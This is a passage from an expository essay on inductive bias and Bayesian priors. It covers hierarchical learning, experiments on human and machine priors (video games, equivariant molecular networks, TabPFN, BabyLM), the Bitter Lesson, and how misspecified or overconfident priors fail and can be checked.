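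Learning from earlier bags still helps under this description. Suppose the bags' proportions follow Beta(0.05, 0.05), a possibility to which the learner gave a prior probability of one in ten. Her total log loss over all the bags is then at most 3.3 bits more than that of someone who knew the distribution from the start. A learner who kept using Beta(1, 1) for every bag would lose, on average, about 0.36 bits more than that person on each pair of marbles, which comes to 36 bits after 100 bags and keeps growing.

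But Yudkowsky's answer limits what compounding can achieve. Earlier bags help with later ones only because her joint prior already made the bags depend on one another. Someone who treated them as independent would learn nothing about the next bag, no matter how many bags they emptied. Learning to learn therefore still requires an initial bias. Gordon and desJardins make the same point about programs that change their own bias, and call such a program "itself just another bias".

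The levels still make the prior easier to specify. Kemp and colleagues note that a single prior over all the θᵢ could give exactly the same predictions, but it would look extremely complicated written out directly, whereas simple priors on α and β generate it. Gordon and desJardins describe an engineer who knows that only 50 of 200 features matter. If her program represents relevance at a separate level, she marks those 50 features. Otherwise, she may have to mark every relevant hypothesis or rewrite the code that generates the hypotheses. The prior at the top level is always one the learner did not learn. Kemp and colleagues hope to make it simple enough that it could plausibly be innate, but admit that it isn't yet clear whether this will work.

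### When learning compounds and when it misleads

Evidence from earlier problems helps with later ones only if the problems share some structure and the learner finds out which ones share it. The shape bias works for solid objects but not for substances such as sand, which are named by material. Kemp and colleagues extended their model to sort categories into kinds, each with its own α and β, without fixing the number of kinds in advance. Given two examples from each of two object categories and two substance categories, the model found two kinds and extended new names by shape for solid things and by material for the others. A learner that pooled all four categories would have had to compromise between the two rules.

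The problems must also be varied enough to distinguish between overhypotheses. Baxter warns that a bias learned from a single task is likely to be specific to that task. Someone who has seen only all-black and all-white bags cannot tell whether every bag has one colour or every bag is either black or white. If they then draw a green marble from a new bag, the first overhypothesis predicts that the rest will be green, while the second doesn't help predict their colour. The choice of problems also mattered in Smith and colleagues' second experiment, where children whose training categories had no common principle learned each category but no general rule.

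Learning on earlier problems can also make the prior worse for later ones. Suppose the marble learner has seen 20 matching pairs and moves to a stack in which every bag is half black and half white. After drawing one black marble, she predicts with 95% confidence that the next will be black, and she is wrong half the time. Her average log loss on the second marble is 2.2 bits, twice what it would be under Beta(1, 1). If she keeps drawing pairs, she will return to even odds between the two priors after about six bags. If she had first seen 200 matching pairs instead of 20, it would take about 85 bags.

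However, once she believes that one marble reveals the colour of the whole bag, she may stop drawing a second. Single marbles provide no evidence about whether bags are uniform, so if the first few bags happen to be uniform, she could keep a false rule indefinitely, however many more bags she samples. The problem gets worse if she treats bags whose colour she has only inferred as further support for the rule, because she is then counting the earlier evidence twice.

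Smith and colleagues say that each thing a child learns changes what she finds easy to learn next. They say their training could speed up learning outside the laboratory only because real object names also tend to group things by shape. They did not test whether a misleading rule slows children down. A child who had learned to extend every name by shape would be quick to learn "cup" and "ball", but on hearing "sand" for a heap on the beach, she might apply the word to other heaps.

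## What experiments on people and machines have measured

The formulas for how much data a prior saves require knowing how probable the truth was under that prior, which people rarely know outside invented examples. Experimenters can instead remove a bias from a learner, or add one, and measure the change in how much time or data it needs.

### Playing a video game without the usual cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, changed a game's appearance so that players could no longer rely on some of their biases. In the game, the player crosses platforms and climbs ladders, avoiding spikes and an angry-looking pink enemy, to fetch a key and then reach a door. All versions had the same layout and the same shortest route. The researchers had 120 people play each version. Each person played only once and was not told the goal.

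The versions hid four kinds of knowledge: what objects mean, for example that keys open doors; what actions objects allow (their affordances), for example that ladders can be climbed; that things which look alike behave alike; and that anything standing out from the background is worth visiting.

| Version | Mean minutes to finish | Mean deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
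| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meaning hidden (objects are plain blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances hidden (empty space looks like platforms and ladders) | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meaning reversed (enemies look like coins, the key looks like spikes) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Affordances and similarity hidden | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Meaning and objects hidden (plain blocks among decoys) | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
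| All four hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the knowledge that objects are worth exploring matters most, followed by visual similarity. This ranking is less certain than it looks, because the two versions of the game behind it each hid a second thing. Hiding objects added 3.4 minutes to the version that already hid meaning, and hiding similarity added 2.9 minutes to the version that already hid affordances. Hiding meaning alone added 2.5 minutes to the original game, and hiding affordances alone added 2.9. The four increases are close in minutes, but the order reverses when they are compared as proportions, since hiding meaning or affordances more than doubled the time, while hiding objects or similarity less than doubled it.

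The joint effect is clearer. Hiding all four added about 18 minutes, but the two versions that each hid one pair added only about six minutes apiece, so players who lost one pair must have been relying on the other. The 20 minutes is probably an underestimate, because the game stopped after 30 minutes and many people gave up before finishing. So many quit that the researchers more than doubled the pay.

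Players also took 1.8 minutes longer with reversed meanings than with no meanings, because they still had a prior about coins and spikes and it was now wrong.

Dubey and colleagues checked whether the altered games were simply harder to see by giving smaller versions to a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. Hiding meaning, affordances or objects made no significant difference to the agent, but it took nearly twice as long when they hid similarity. They attribute this slowdown to the agent's convolutional network, which has a similarity prior built in because it detects the same patterns everywhere on the screen.

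In another small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with altered ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. The pictures therefore account for a factor of about two in a gap of more than a thousandfold. Players still knew what arrow keys do and that games have goals, and they may also learn better than the agent. The agent dates from 2018, so its results are weak evidence about current agents.

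Dubey and colleagues also built a game in which players' priors lowered their scores. A princess stood in plain view, and rewards were hidden elsewhere. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

### Molecules in every orientation

If a chemist turns a molecule round, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms turn with it. An ordinary neural network doesn't know this and has to learn it from examples. Engineers can instead build an equivariant network, whose output turns with its input whatever its weights are. In symbols, for every rotation g and every input x,

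f(g·x) = g·f(x)

This is a restriction bias, and unlike most such biases it is known to be exactly right for molecules.

Early results suggested that building symmetry into a network greatly reduced the data it needed. In *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials*, Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2021) trained an equivariant network called NequIP on 133 arrangements of water and ice molecules. They compared it with DeepMD, an older network trained on 133,500. On liquid water, NequIP's force error was about 30% of DeepMD's.

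The thousandfold reduction in training data needs some qualification. NequIP's energy errors were larger than DeepMD's on all four kinds of water and ice. When Batzner and colleagues gave energy more weight in training, the energy errors on ice shrank, but the force errors rose above DeepMD's in three of the four cases. An arrangement of 100 atoms also supplies 300 force components and an energy, so the number of arrangements understates the amount of data. The two networks also differ in more than symmetry. NequIP needed between 100 and 250 arrangements of water to reach a force error similar to that of another older network trained on 1,303, a five- to thirteenfold reduction.

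Batzner and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, in which they switched off the parts of NequIP that carry directions and left only those that carry plain numbers, such as distances. With 1,000 training examples of aspirin, the force error was 41.9 without directions and 12.9 with the simplest kind of directional information. But the cut-down network also respected rotation, because distances don't change when a molecule turns. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, points out that nearly all competitive models of this kind respect rotation, and that the choice is how deeply to carry the symmetry through the network.

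The more surprising result concerned the learning curve. The error of a network trained on N examples usually follows a power law,

error ≈ a × N^(−β)

The network needs about (a/ε)^(1/β) examples to reach an error ε. Most improvements in method lower a without changing β, which saves the same proportion of data at any target error. NequIP's directional parts raised β, so the proportion saved grows as the target error gets smaller.

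By 2024, some prominent projects had dropped equivariance. The designers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, replaced it with data augmentation, training the network on rotated copies of each example. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this choice by comparing a standard transformer with an equivariant one of similar design. Each network was given a simulated scene of solid objects falling and colliding at two moments, and had to predict the scene at the next.

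With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the standard one at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The standard transformer's error fell as the 0.268 power of computation, so halving it would take about 13 times as much computation. The equivariant transformer's exponent was slightly lower, at 0.236. If these trends continued, the two curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested, but the difference between the exponents is within the margin of error.

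When Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the computing budget and reduced the number of distinct examples, the standard transformer fell much further behind. With augmentation, it caught up completely after thousands of passes through the examples, so the spare computation could make up for what its structure lacked.

The 13-fold advantage in computation may disappear in practice because it counts theoretical operations. Two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time, with the equivariant one slower because it uses the hardware less efficiently. The standard transformer also had substantial inductive biases. Like the equivariant network, it ignored the order in which the parts of a scene were listed and moved each object as a rigid whole.

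Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, also studied molecules, using 34 million training examples, and found that the data exponent β itself depends on the architecture. The last column of the table is calculated from β, since halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

| Network | How it handles rotation | β | Data needed to halve the error |
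|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Must learn it | 0.31 | 9.4 times as much |
| EGNN | Carries vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 5.9 times |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which do not change | 0.50 | 4 times |
| eSEN | Carries more detailed directional quantities | 0.75 | 2.5 times |

On these figures, the built-in bias becomes more valuable as the amount of data grows. The networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared them by computation, whether measured in operations or in hours of computer time. They also trained the unconstrained network for 100 passes over 1% of the data. Without rotated copies of the examples, it eventually began to overfit, or fit accidents of the training examples. With this augmentation, it improved as fast as it had on fresh data, but eSEN's lead still grew as computation increased.

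It isn't clear why the exponents differ so much. In one theory, β is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions in the problem. A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and rotation accounts for three of them, so removing rotation should raise β from 0.31 to about 0.33. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that the change is far larger than such a reduction would suggest. The four networks also differ in other ways, including how many atoms they treat together, and some of the gain may come from those differences. But within eSEN alone, adding more detailed directional quantities also improved the exponent for computation.

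The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh avoided plain transformers because their training became unstable, but Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained one successfully in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. Their transformer had a billion adjustable weights and received only the type and coordinates of each atom, plus overall properties such as charge. On some measures it was competitive with an eSEN network trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. One comparison at one size can't show which network improves faster, so it doesn't refute the exponents, but it does show that a large unconstrained network need not be far behind.

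The transformer also learned some of the physics that engineers usually build in. In its early layers, attention between atoms fell off roughly with the inverse square of the distance, as electrical forces do, and dropped away at 6 to 12 ångströms, where engineers commonly cut off interactions by hand. In a separate test with invented forces and about a thousandth of the data, a transformer reproduced the rank order of the fall-off rates but not their values, which became more accurate with more data and a larger network.

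*Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (McConkey, Balla and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that estimate the effect of eddies too small for a turbulence simulation to resolve. An equivariant network that received the surrounding flow as input did best on every test of generalization, with about half as many weights as its ordinary counterpart, which was trained on rotated copies of the data. Networks that received data from only a single point did no better than a formula from 1979, whether or not they were equivariant, so equivariance did not make up for the missing information.

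*Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) compared networks on two large molecular systems, using 30% to 100% of the training data. The equivariant version, which has symmetry built in, was generally more data-efficient, but on some systems a version without equivariance matched or beat it once it had most of the data. The review *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) treats the choice between built-in and learned symmetry as unsettled. It credits built-in symmetry with physical consistency and better use of small datasets, and learned symmetry with less computation and easier scaling to very large datasets.

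### A prior made of invented tables

Engineers can also put a bias into the training data and leave the architecture general. TabPFN, a transformer that fills in missing entries in a table column, learned from tables that a program generated. The program draws a random diagram of which variables influence which, adds random formulas and noise, and generates rows. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that there were about 130 million such tables. For each one, the network saw some complete rows and had to predict the missing entries in others. A user gives it a real table in the same form, say patients with known and unknown diagnoses, and it predicts the unknown ones without further training.

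This trains the network to imitate Bayes' rule. Let φ stand for the process that generated a table, D for the complete rows, x for the known entries of a new row and y for the missing one. The best possible prediction is

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, φ) P(φ | D) dφ

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for any realistic prior. But a network that achieves the lowest average log loss on tables drawn from the prior must make the predictions the integral would give. Suppose a program repeatedly picks a proportion of white swans at random between 0 and 1 and generates swans at that rate. A network trained to predict whether the next swan is white would come close to Laplace's rule without being given the formula. McCoy and Griffiths had a similar aim when they trained a network on invented languages.

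The approach suits small tables, where a few hundred rows leave many patterns possible. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the designers intended the original TabPFN for at most 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical features, and it did less well with categorical features such as blood type. The second version, published in *Nature* in 2025, had a richer prior and a new architecture. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out that because both changed at once, the gains cannot be credited to the prior alone.

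The next version, described in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), has a deeper network and was trained on a broader range of invented tables. Testing every combination of settings, including those of the program that invents the tables, would have taken too much computation. The developers instead trained models with some combinations and used the second version to predict how well 10,000 others would do, so they chose the new prior partly from predictions that depended on the old one.

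How much an invented prior helps depends on whether real tables resemble the invented ones. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes a later group of such models, makes this point about the whole approach. Baxter's theorem about related tasks similarly required new tasks to come from the same environment as the old ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes that no single program for generating tables is likely to cover the variety of real ones. Later developers have therefore mixed several kinds of invented data or added real tables. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites one model that learned from real tables and was competitive with those trained on invented ones, and another that improved on TabPFN's second version by training it further on real tables. The hand-written prior was evidently useful, but it left out patterns that real data could supply.

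### Learning a language from a child's share of text

Developers typically train large language models on trillions of words, far more than any child hears. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on far less text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which limit training data to 100 million and 10 million words and test the models on syntax.

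*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) cites several early attempts to supply a bias in place of the missing text. One group reordered the sentences by difficulty, and another trained the model to infer grammar before training it on ordinary text. A third changed the training task so that the model worked with the meanings of hidden words as well as the words themselves.

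The ratio of 10,000 is a poor measure of how much better a child's priors are. A large model also learns facts, programming and dozens of languages from its text, and its developers had no reason to stop training once it had learned English grammar. A child gets much more than words, since she can see what people are talking about and they answer her. The organizers have added a track with images and another in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. If a text-only model does worse than a child given the same number of words, part of the gap may come from the evidence it lacks, and only the rest can be due to its priors.

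### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems tends to lose in the long run to general methods that can use more computation. As Ngo and Ravanbakhsh summarize the implication for symmetry, a large enough model can learn it unaided, so engineers needn't build it in. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, became a standard example. A convolutional network is built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture, while a vision transformer has much less built in and has to learn such regularities. Kreiman and colleagues cite vision transformers among the evidence that flexible models can outperform hand-designed biases when there is enough data.

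People often conclude from this history that built-in biases help when data are scarce and lose their value or do harm when data are plentiful. The first part of this conclusion has held up well. In nearly every comparison between equivariant and ordinary networks, the built-in symmetry helped most, or at least clearly, when there were few examples. Where data augmentation closed the gap, it required much more computation.

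Whether a bias still matters as data accumulate depends on the kind of bias. A prior about a single number, such as a drug's success rate, is equivalent to a fixed number of observations and soon stops mattering. A symmetry keeps helping because it applies to each new detail the network has to learn. McConkey and colleagues' turbulence simulations run on a cubic grid, which looks the same after any of 24 rotations. A learner that merely stored patterns would have to see each one in up to 24 orientations, so knowing the symmetry would reduce the examples it needs by a factor of up to 24, however many patterns there are. Real networks save less, because they also generalize in other ways and can learn a little of the symmetry from the data. Still, Brehmer and colleagues found a constant factor for computation, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found one that grows.

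An inductive bias can still be valuable when augmentation lets an ordinary network catch up, because the engineer who rotates the training examples has to know that rotation makes no difference, which is the same knowledge that another engineer builds into the network. Similarly, TabPFN has the kind of general architecture Sutton favors, but people designed the tables it learned from. A better test of his argument is a network that gets the symmetry from neither its architecture nor augmented data. Kreiman and colleagues' transformer comes closer, since it learned much of the structure itself, though it had millions of molecules to learn from.

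Sutton's argument also assumes that learners will have enough data to use the extra computation on. That is no longer a safe assumption for language models, and papers now study how to train them when text is the limit. These include *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). The last of these covers regularization, the family of methods that includes Wilson's penalty on high powers. All three cite work on diffusion language models, which learn to restore hidden words in any order, whereas ordinary models predict only the next word. One of the papers they cite is titled *Diffusion beats autoregressive in data-constrained settings*. If that claim holds up, the reason may resemble augmentation, since hiding different words each time gives the model new exercises from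 the same sentence. It would also mean that the less restrictive order of prediction can work better when data is scarce and computation is plentiful, which the simple rule does not predict.

When data is plentiful, a built-in bias should be harmful only if it is false or only approximately true. Rotation symmetry is exact for molecules, and none of these experiments found that building it in made a network much less accurate, though it can make one slower. Many networks also ignore atoms beyond a fixed cutoff distance, which is an approximation. In the later layers of Kreiman and colleagues' transformer, isolated atoms attended to more distant atoms than crowded ones did, and a fixed cutoff can't adjust in this way. When data is scarce, a cutoff helps by excluding thousands of irrelevant pairs of atoms that the network would otherwise have to learn to ignore. With enough data, the cutoff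 could become the main source of error, and more examples would not remove that error. The largest experiments may not have reached that point, because the eSEN network that Kreiman and colleagues used for comparison has a fixed cutoff and their transformer did not clearly beat it.

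## How a strong prior goes wrong and how the error can be detected

Many errors in a prior disappear with enough data, unlike the error from a fixed cutoff. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two learners with different priors will come to agree if they see enough of the same data and agreed at the start about what is possible.

### When different priors lead to the same opinion

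Let P and Q be two learners' priors over endless sequences of observations. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, give the condition as follows: any event that has probability zero under P must also have probability zero under Q. If so, then with probability 1 according to Q, the distance

d = largest value, over all events E, of |P(E | data) − Q(E | data)|

shrinks to zero as the data accumulate. They also show that the condition is essentially necessary.

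The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because E can be an event in the distant future. Suppose one learner is certain that a coin is fair and another follows Laplace's rule. If the coin is fair, their forecasts for the next toss will converge on 1/2. But they will always disagree about the long-run proportion of heads. The first learner is certain it will be exactly 1/2, while the second spreads her prior over a continuous range and so gives that exact value probability zero. If she moves even 1% of her prior to "exactly fair", her forecasts will converge on the first learner's for the long-run proportion too.

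Predictions can agree and still be inaccurate. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the theorem, on its usual Bayesian reading, concerns only what a Bayesian believes. The theorem also implies accuracy if Q is the process that generates the data, but then P must not rule out anything that process could do, and the learner cannot check this in advance.

The theorem doesn't specify how quickly learners will agree, either. Suppose a treatment works 80% of the time, and two doctors consider only the rates 80% and 75%. One initially gives the true rate a probability of 90%, and the other gives it 10%. Each patient provides 0.01 bits of evidence for the true rate on average, so a hundred patients provide about one bit, which moves the doctors to about 95% and 18%. If results are average, both will be above 99% after a thousand patients. But if only a hundred patients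 will ever exist, the guarantee of eventual agreement is of little use.

### Zero probability on the truth

People often adopt a prior so strong that no data could change it, without noticing that they have. Someone who uses Laplace's rule to predict the color of ravens seems open-minded, but her probability that the next *n* ravens will all be black approaches zero as *n* grows. She therefore gives "all ravens are black" a probability of zero, and seeing a million black ravens will not raise it. The mistake comes from using a continuous prior for a question in which one exact value matters. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to the same example. A learner who gives the true process any positive weight will eventually be right about whether all ravens are black.

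A tiny probability can be as bad as zero in practice. If a learner gives the true hypothesis a prior of 2⁻²⁰⁰, a hundred observations that each provide one bit of evidence for it will raise its probability only to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

### Confidence in a wrong hypothesis

When every hypothesis in the learner's space is false, she may still become confident in one of them, even one that is not the nearest to the truth.

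In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) consider a learner who thinks a fair coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and who starts with even odds. The two hypotheses are equally wrong, so no amount of data should favour one over the other. But each head adds 0.58 bits in favour of 60%, and each tail adds 0.58 bits in favour of 40%. Her log odds therefore take a random walk, and after n tosses they are typically about 0.58 × √n bits from zero. After a million tosses, she typically favours one hypothesis by more than 500 bits, and chance alone determines which one.

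| Tosses | Datasets that leave her less than 99% sure of either hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, equally likely at the start: that it lands heads 42% of the time or 60% of the time. Since 42% is nearer the truth, she will favor it eventually. After 1,000 tosses, though, there is about a 15% chance that she will be more than 99% sure the answer is 60%. Yang and Zhu suspect that something similar happens when biologists infer evolutionary trees from DNA. Bayesian programs give branches a probability of 100% so often that biologists commonly report only the lower probabilities. Yet different models of how DNA changes can produce conflicting trees from the same data.

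A richer hypothesis space doesn't always help. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) had a Bayesian program fit a curve to points. It could use polynomials of any degree up to 50, with a prior that favoured low degrees, and it assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. That assumption was wrong, because about half the points lay exactly at (0, 0), with no noise. The others had x-values spread between −1 and 1 and y-values scattered around zero. The best curve was therefore the flat line y = 0, which the program could represent and had given a substantial prior. Yet after 100 points, it was averaging over wiggly curves and predicting badly.

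This happens because Bayes' rule favors a low log loss for the averaged forecast. The flat line has a single noise level, which is too large at x = 0 and too small elsewhere. A forecast averaged over many curves can be narrow at x = 0, where the curves nearly agree, and wide elsewhere, where they differ. That matches the real noise better, so the wiggly curves keep their weight even though each one describes the data poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because the average describes the data in fewer bits than the best single hypothesis.

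In the main experiment, the program chose among 50 variables, of which four mattered. When its assumption about noise was true, it did very well, and adding another 50 irrelevant variables made almost no difference. When the assumption was false, it chose models that were too complex and overestimated its accuracy. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed even larger ones when the extra variables were added. This result limits Wilson's advice to admit every hypothesis and prefer the simple ones. The program followed that advice and still failed, because all its hypotheses shared the false assumption about noise.

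Their remedy is to count each bit of evidence for less than a bit:

log₂(posterior odds) = log₂(prior odds) + η × bits of evidence

With η at about 0.4, the program predicted well in the polynomial example. To choose η, Grünwald and van Ommen forecast each point from the ones before it, using a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior instead of the posterior average, and keep the value of η with the lowest expected log loss. Hypotheses that predict well only in combination score badly on this test. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to cause problems, and they have not proved that the failure would persist with unlimited data. They cite later work in which the remedy clearly helped on several real datasets.

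### Failure in very large hypothesis spaces

A learner can also go wrong when the truth is in her hypothesis space. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) explain that this can happen in the long run with a die that has infinitely many faces, but not with a coin or an ordinary die if the prior allows for the true probabilities and the values around them.

Suppose someone repeatedly counts how many tosses a coin takes to land heads. If the coin lands heads a quarter of the time, the counts follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior over all distributions on the positive whole numbers that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution. A learner who uses that prior will nevertheless become certain, as the data accumulate, that the parameter is 3/4.

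This is possible because "near the truth" has more than one meaning. Two distributions can give almost the same probability to every outcome and still differ by an enormous factor on the rare ones. With infinitely many outcomes, rare ones keep turning up, and each can lower a hypothesis's log-likelihood by many bits. If nearly all the prior's weight near the truth is on hypotheses that give rare outcomes far too little probability, the evidence will count against them.

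Freedman later showed that, in a topological sense of "most", most combinations of a prior and a true distribution fail like this. Yet a 1948 theorem by Joseph Doob shows that every such learner is certain in advance that she will converge on the truth. Both results can hold because her prior gives a total probability of zero to the cases in which she fails, so her confidence that she will learn is not evidence that she will.

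Bayesian statisticians tended to reply that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman answered with priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. In one example, a scientist repeatedly measures an unknown quantity without knowing how her errors are distributed, and she uses a prior for the error distribution that was standard at the time. For some distributions with three humps, her estimate ends up too high by a fixed amount about half the time and too low by the same amount otherwise, however many measurements she takes. The mean or median of her measurements would have converged on the right answer. Her estimate would also have converged if the error distribution had been well behaved with a single hump.

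A vague prior can also lead a learner astray. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (1998), Diaconis and Freedman studied a problem with an unlimited number of yes-or-no features. Bell-shaped priors led to the truth in every case, but with flat priors "inconsistency is the rule".

When a commenter raised these results under *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky said he had not read the paper and does not believe in infinite sets. The commenter replied that a learner in a large but finite space can still take a very long time to converge. The slow recovery in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment suggests this is a real risk, although their program failed for a different reason.

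### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 32 on a hypothesis, or −5 bits, and reads a study that provides 5 bits of evidence for it. She should now be at even odds. A year later a colleague asks for her prior, and she says "about even". He shows her the same study and she adds its 5 bits again, so she counts the evidence twice and ends up at 32 to 1 in favour.

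| | Log odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the study | −5 | 1 to 32 |
| Study counted once | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Study counted twice | 5 | 32 to 1 |

She is now 97% confident, but the study justifies only 50%. The error is in what she called her prior, so her second calculation looks correct. Other people's opinions can have the same effect. If four colleagues favour the hypothesis because of this one study, and she counts each as an independent source worth 5 bits, her odds will move from 1:32 to about 33,000:1.

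Another commenter on *Inductive Bias* asked whether a prior that comes from experience is really an unnoticed posterior. It can be both, as long as the forecaster keeps track of the evidence behind it. In principle, Hutter's method lets her do this by starting with a prior that ignores her experience, treating that experience as data, and using the resulting posterior as her prior for the new problem. Nobody can do this for a lifetime of experience, but she can list the main observations behind her opinion and leave them out when she later updates on new data. If she can't tell how far two pieces of evidence overlap, she can calculate the answer with and without the overlap.

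### Checking a prior against the data

A prior predictive check, which the statistician George Box proposed in 1980, tests whether the actual data would have been surprising under the learner's prior. Take the Beta(2, 8) prior for a drug's success rate, which centres on 20%, and suppose that eight patients in ten recover. The probability of eight or more recoveries is 0.4% under this prior and 27% under a flat one. The posterior estimate alone would not reveal the problem, because it is 50%, which looks reasonable even though it is far from both the prior's centre and the data.

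A surprising result doesn't show which of the learner's assumptions is wrong. In 2006, Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov proposed checking the model and the prior separately. A learner estimating a treatment's success rate should first ask whether any constant rate could explain the data. If the first five patients recovered and the next five did not, the rate may not be constant. The learner should check the prior only if some constant rate fits. The prior conflicts with the data if it made that rate improbable.

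Passing such a check is weak evidence for a prior, because a vague prior passes almost any check. The flat prior gives each number of recoveries from zero to ten the same probability, so no number would surprise her. She also has to choose the check before she looks at the data, since any large dataset contains something improbable.

Grünwald and van Ommen give an example of a check that someone could choose in advance. If a learner's assumptions are right, her averaged forecasts have a probability of at most 2⁻ᴷ of beating the hypothesis that generated the data by K bits or more. In one run of their experiment, after about 90 data points, the averaged forecasts were so far ahead of the best single hypothesis that the bound was below one in ten trillion. They knew the best hypothesis because they had designed the problem. In a real case, where the best hypothesis is unknown, the learner can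 use the η procedure instead, which the longer version of the paper (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) loosely describes as a prior predictive check. If the best η is far below 1, she should suspect her assumptions.

### Scoring predictions made in advance

Predictions made in advance prevent double counting, because nobody can build a prior from data that do not exist yet. Suppose two researchers, one with the Beta(2, 8) prior and one with the flat prior, each forecast every patient's result before it is known. After eight of ten patients recover, the first researcher's total log loss is 4.7 bits higher than the second's. That difference is exactly the evidence for the flat prior over the Beta(2, 8) prior, measured in bits as it would be for any two hypotheses.

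Log loss can miss errors, though. In the polynomial example, the averaged forecasts had a good log loss but the program's estimate of the curve was bad, so someone who needs the curve should score that estimate directly.

Forecasters may also try to pass the test without knowing anything. Pomatto and colleagues study a tester who asks a forecaster for probabilities and rejects them if an event happens that the forecaster called very improbable. The forecaster may be ignorant and may choose the probabilities at random. If the tester accepts only opinions to which Blackwell and Dubins's conclusion applies, she can design a test that an honest expert expects to pass and that an ignorant forecaster is certain to fail on some possible run of data, though he may pass on others. If she accepts a wider class of opinions, including some that never converge, an ignorant forecaster can pass any test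 that is fair to honest experts, almost as reliably as they can.

### Trying other priors

In a sensitivity analysis, the learner repeats her calculation with other priors that seem reasonable. If she is estimating a drug's success rate, Beta(8, 2), flat and Beta(2, 8) priors lead to very different estimates after ten patients but nearly the same estimate after 1,000. Her conclusion therefore depends on her prior only in the smaller trial.

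Diaconis and Freedman derive a formula for how much a very small change in the prior can matter. The change in the posterior can be as large as the change in the prior multiplied by

probability of the data under the best-fitting hypothesis / probability of the data under the whole prior

For eight recoveries in ten, this ratio is 3.3 with the flat prior and 86 with Beta(2, 8). If a learner moves 1% of her prior to a success rate of exactly 80%, the posterior probability of that rate is 3% if the rest of her prior is flat and 47% if the rest is Beta(2, 8). She should not rely on a conclusion that depends on what she did with 1% of her prior. The ratio is large with Beta(2, 8) because that prior made the data improbable, so computing the ratio is another way to detect a conflict between prior and data.

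A sensitivity analysis shows how much the choice of prior matters but not which prior is right, and it covers only the priors someone thinks to try. Grünwald and van Ommen repeated some of their runs with a flat prior over the number of variables and got indistinguishable results. All the priors shared the false assumption about noise, so getting the same results was no reason to trust them.

### Keeping a reserve

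A learner can limit the damage in advance by keeping part of her prior for a broad alternative. If she gives a share r to the alternative and the rest to her favoured view, then by the bound on log loss that Hutter reviews,

extra loss if the favoured view is right ≤ log₂(1 / (1 − r))

extra loss compared with using the alternative alone ≤ log₂(1 / r)

| Reserve | Most it costs the favoured view, in bits | Most she loses to the alternative, in bits |
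|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No limit |
| 1% | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

These figures are totals for the whole run of data, however long it is. The 10% reserve therefore does very little harm if the strong prior is right, and it protects the researcher if that prior is wrong. Suppose the researcher who favours Beta(2, 8) gives 10% of the weight to the flat prior. If eight patients in ten recover, the flat prior's weight rises to 74%, and her estimate of the recovery rate is 69% instead of 50%. If two in ten recover, as she expected, the reserve changes her estimate only from 20.0% to 20.2%.

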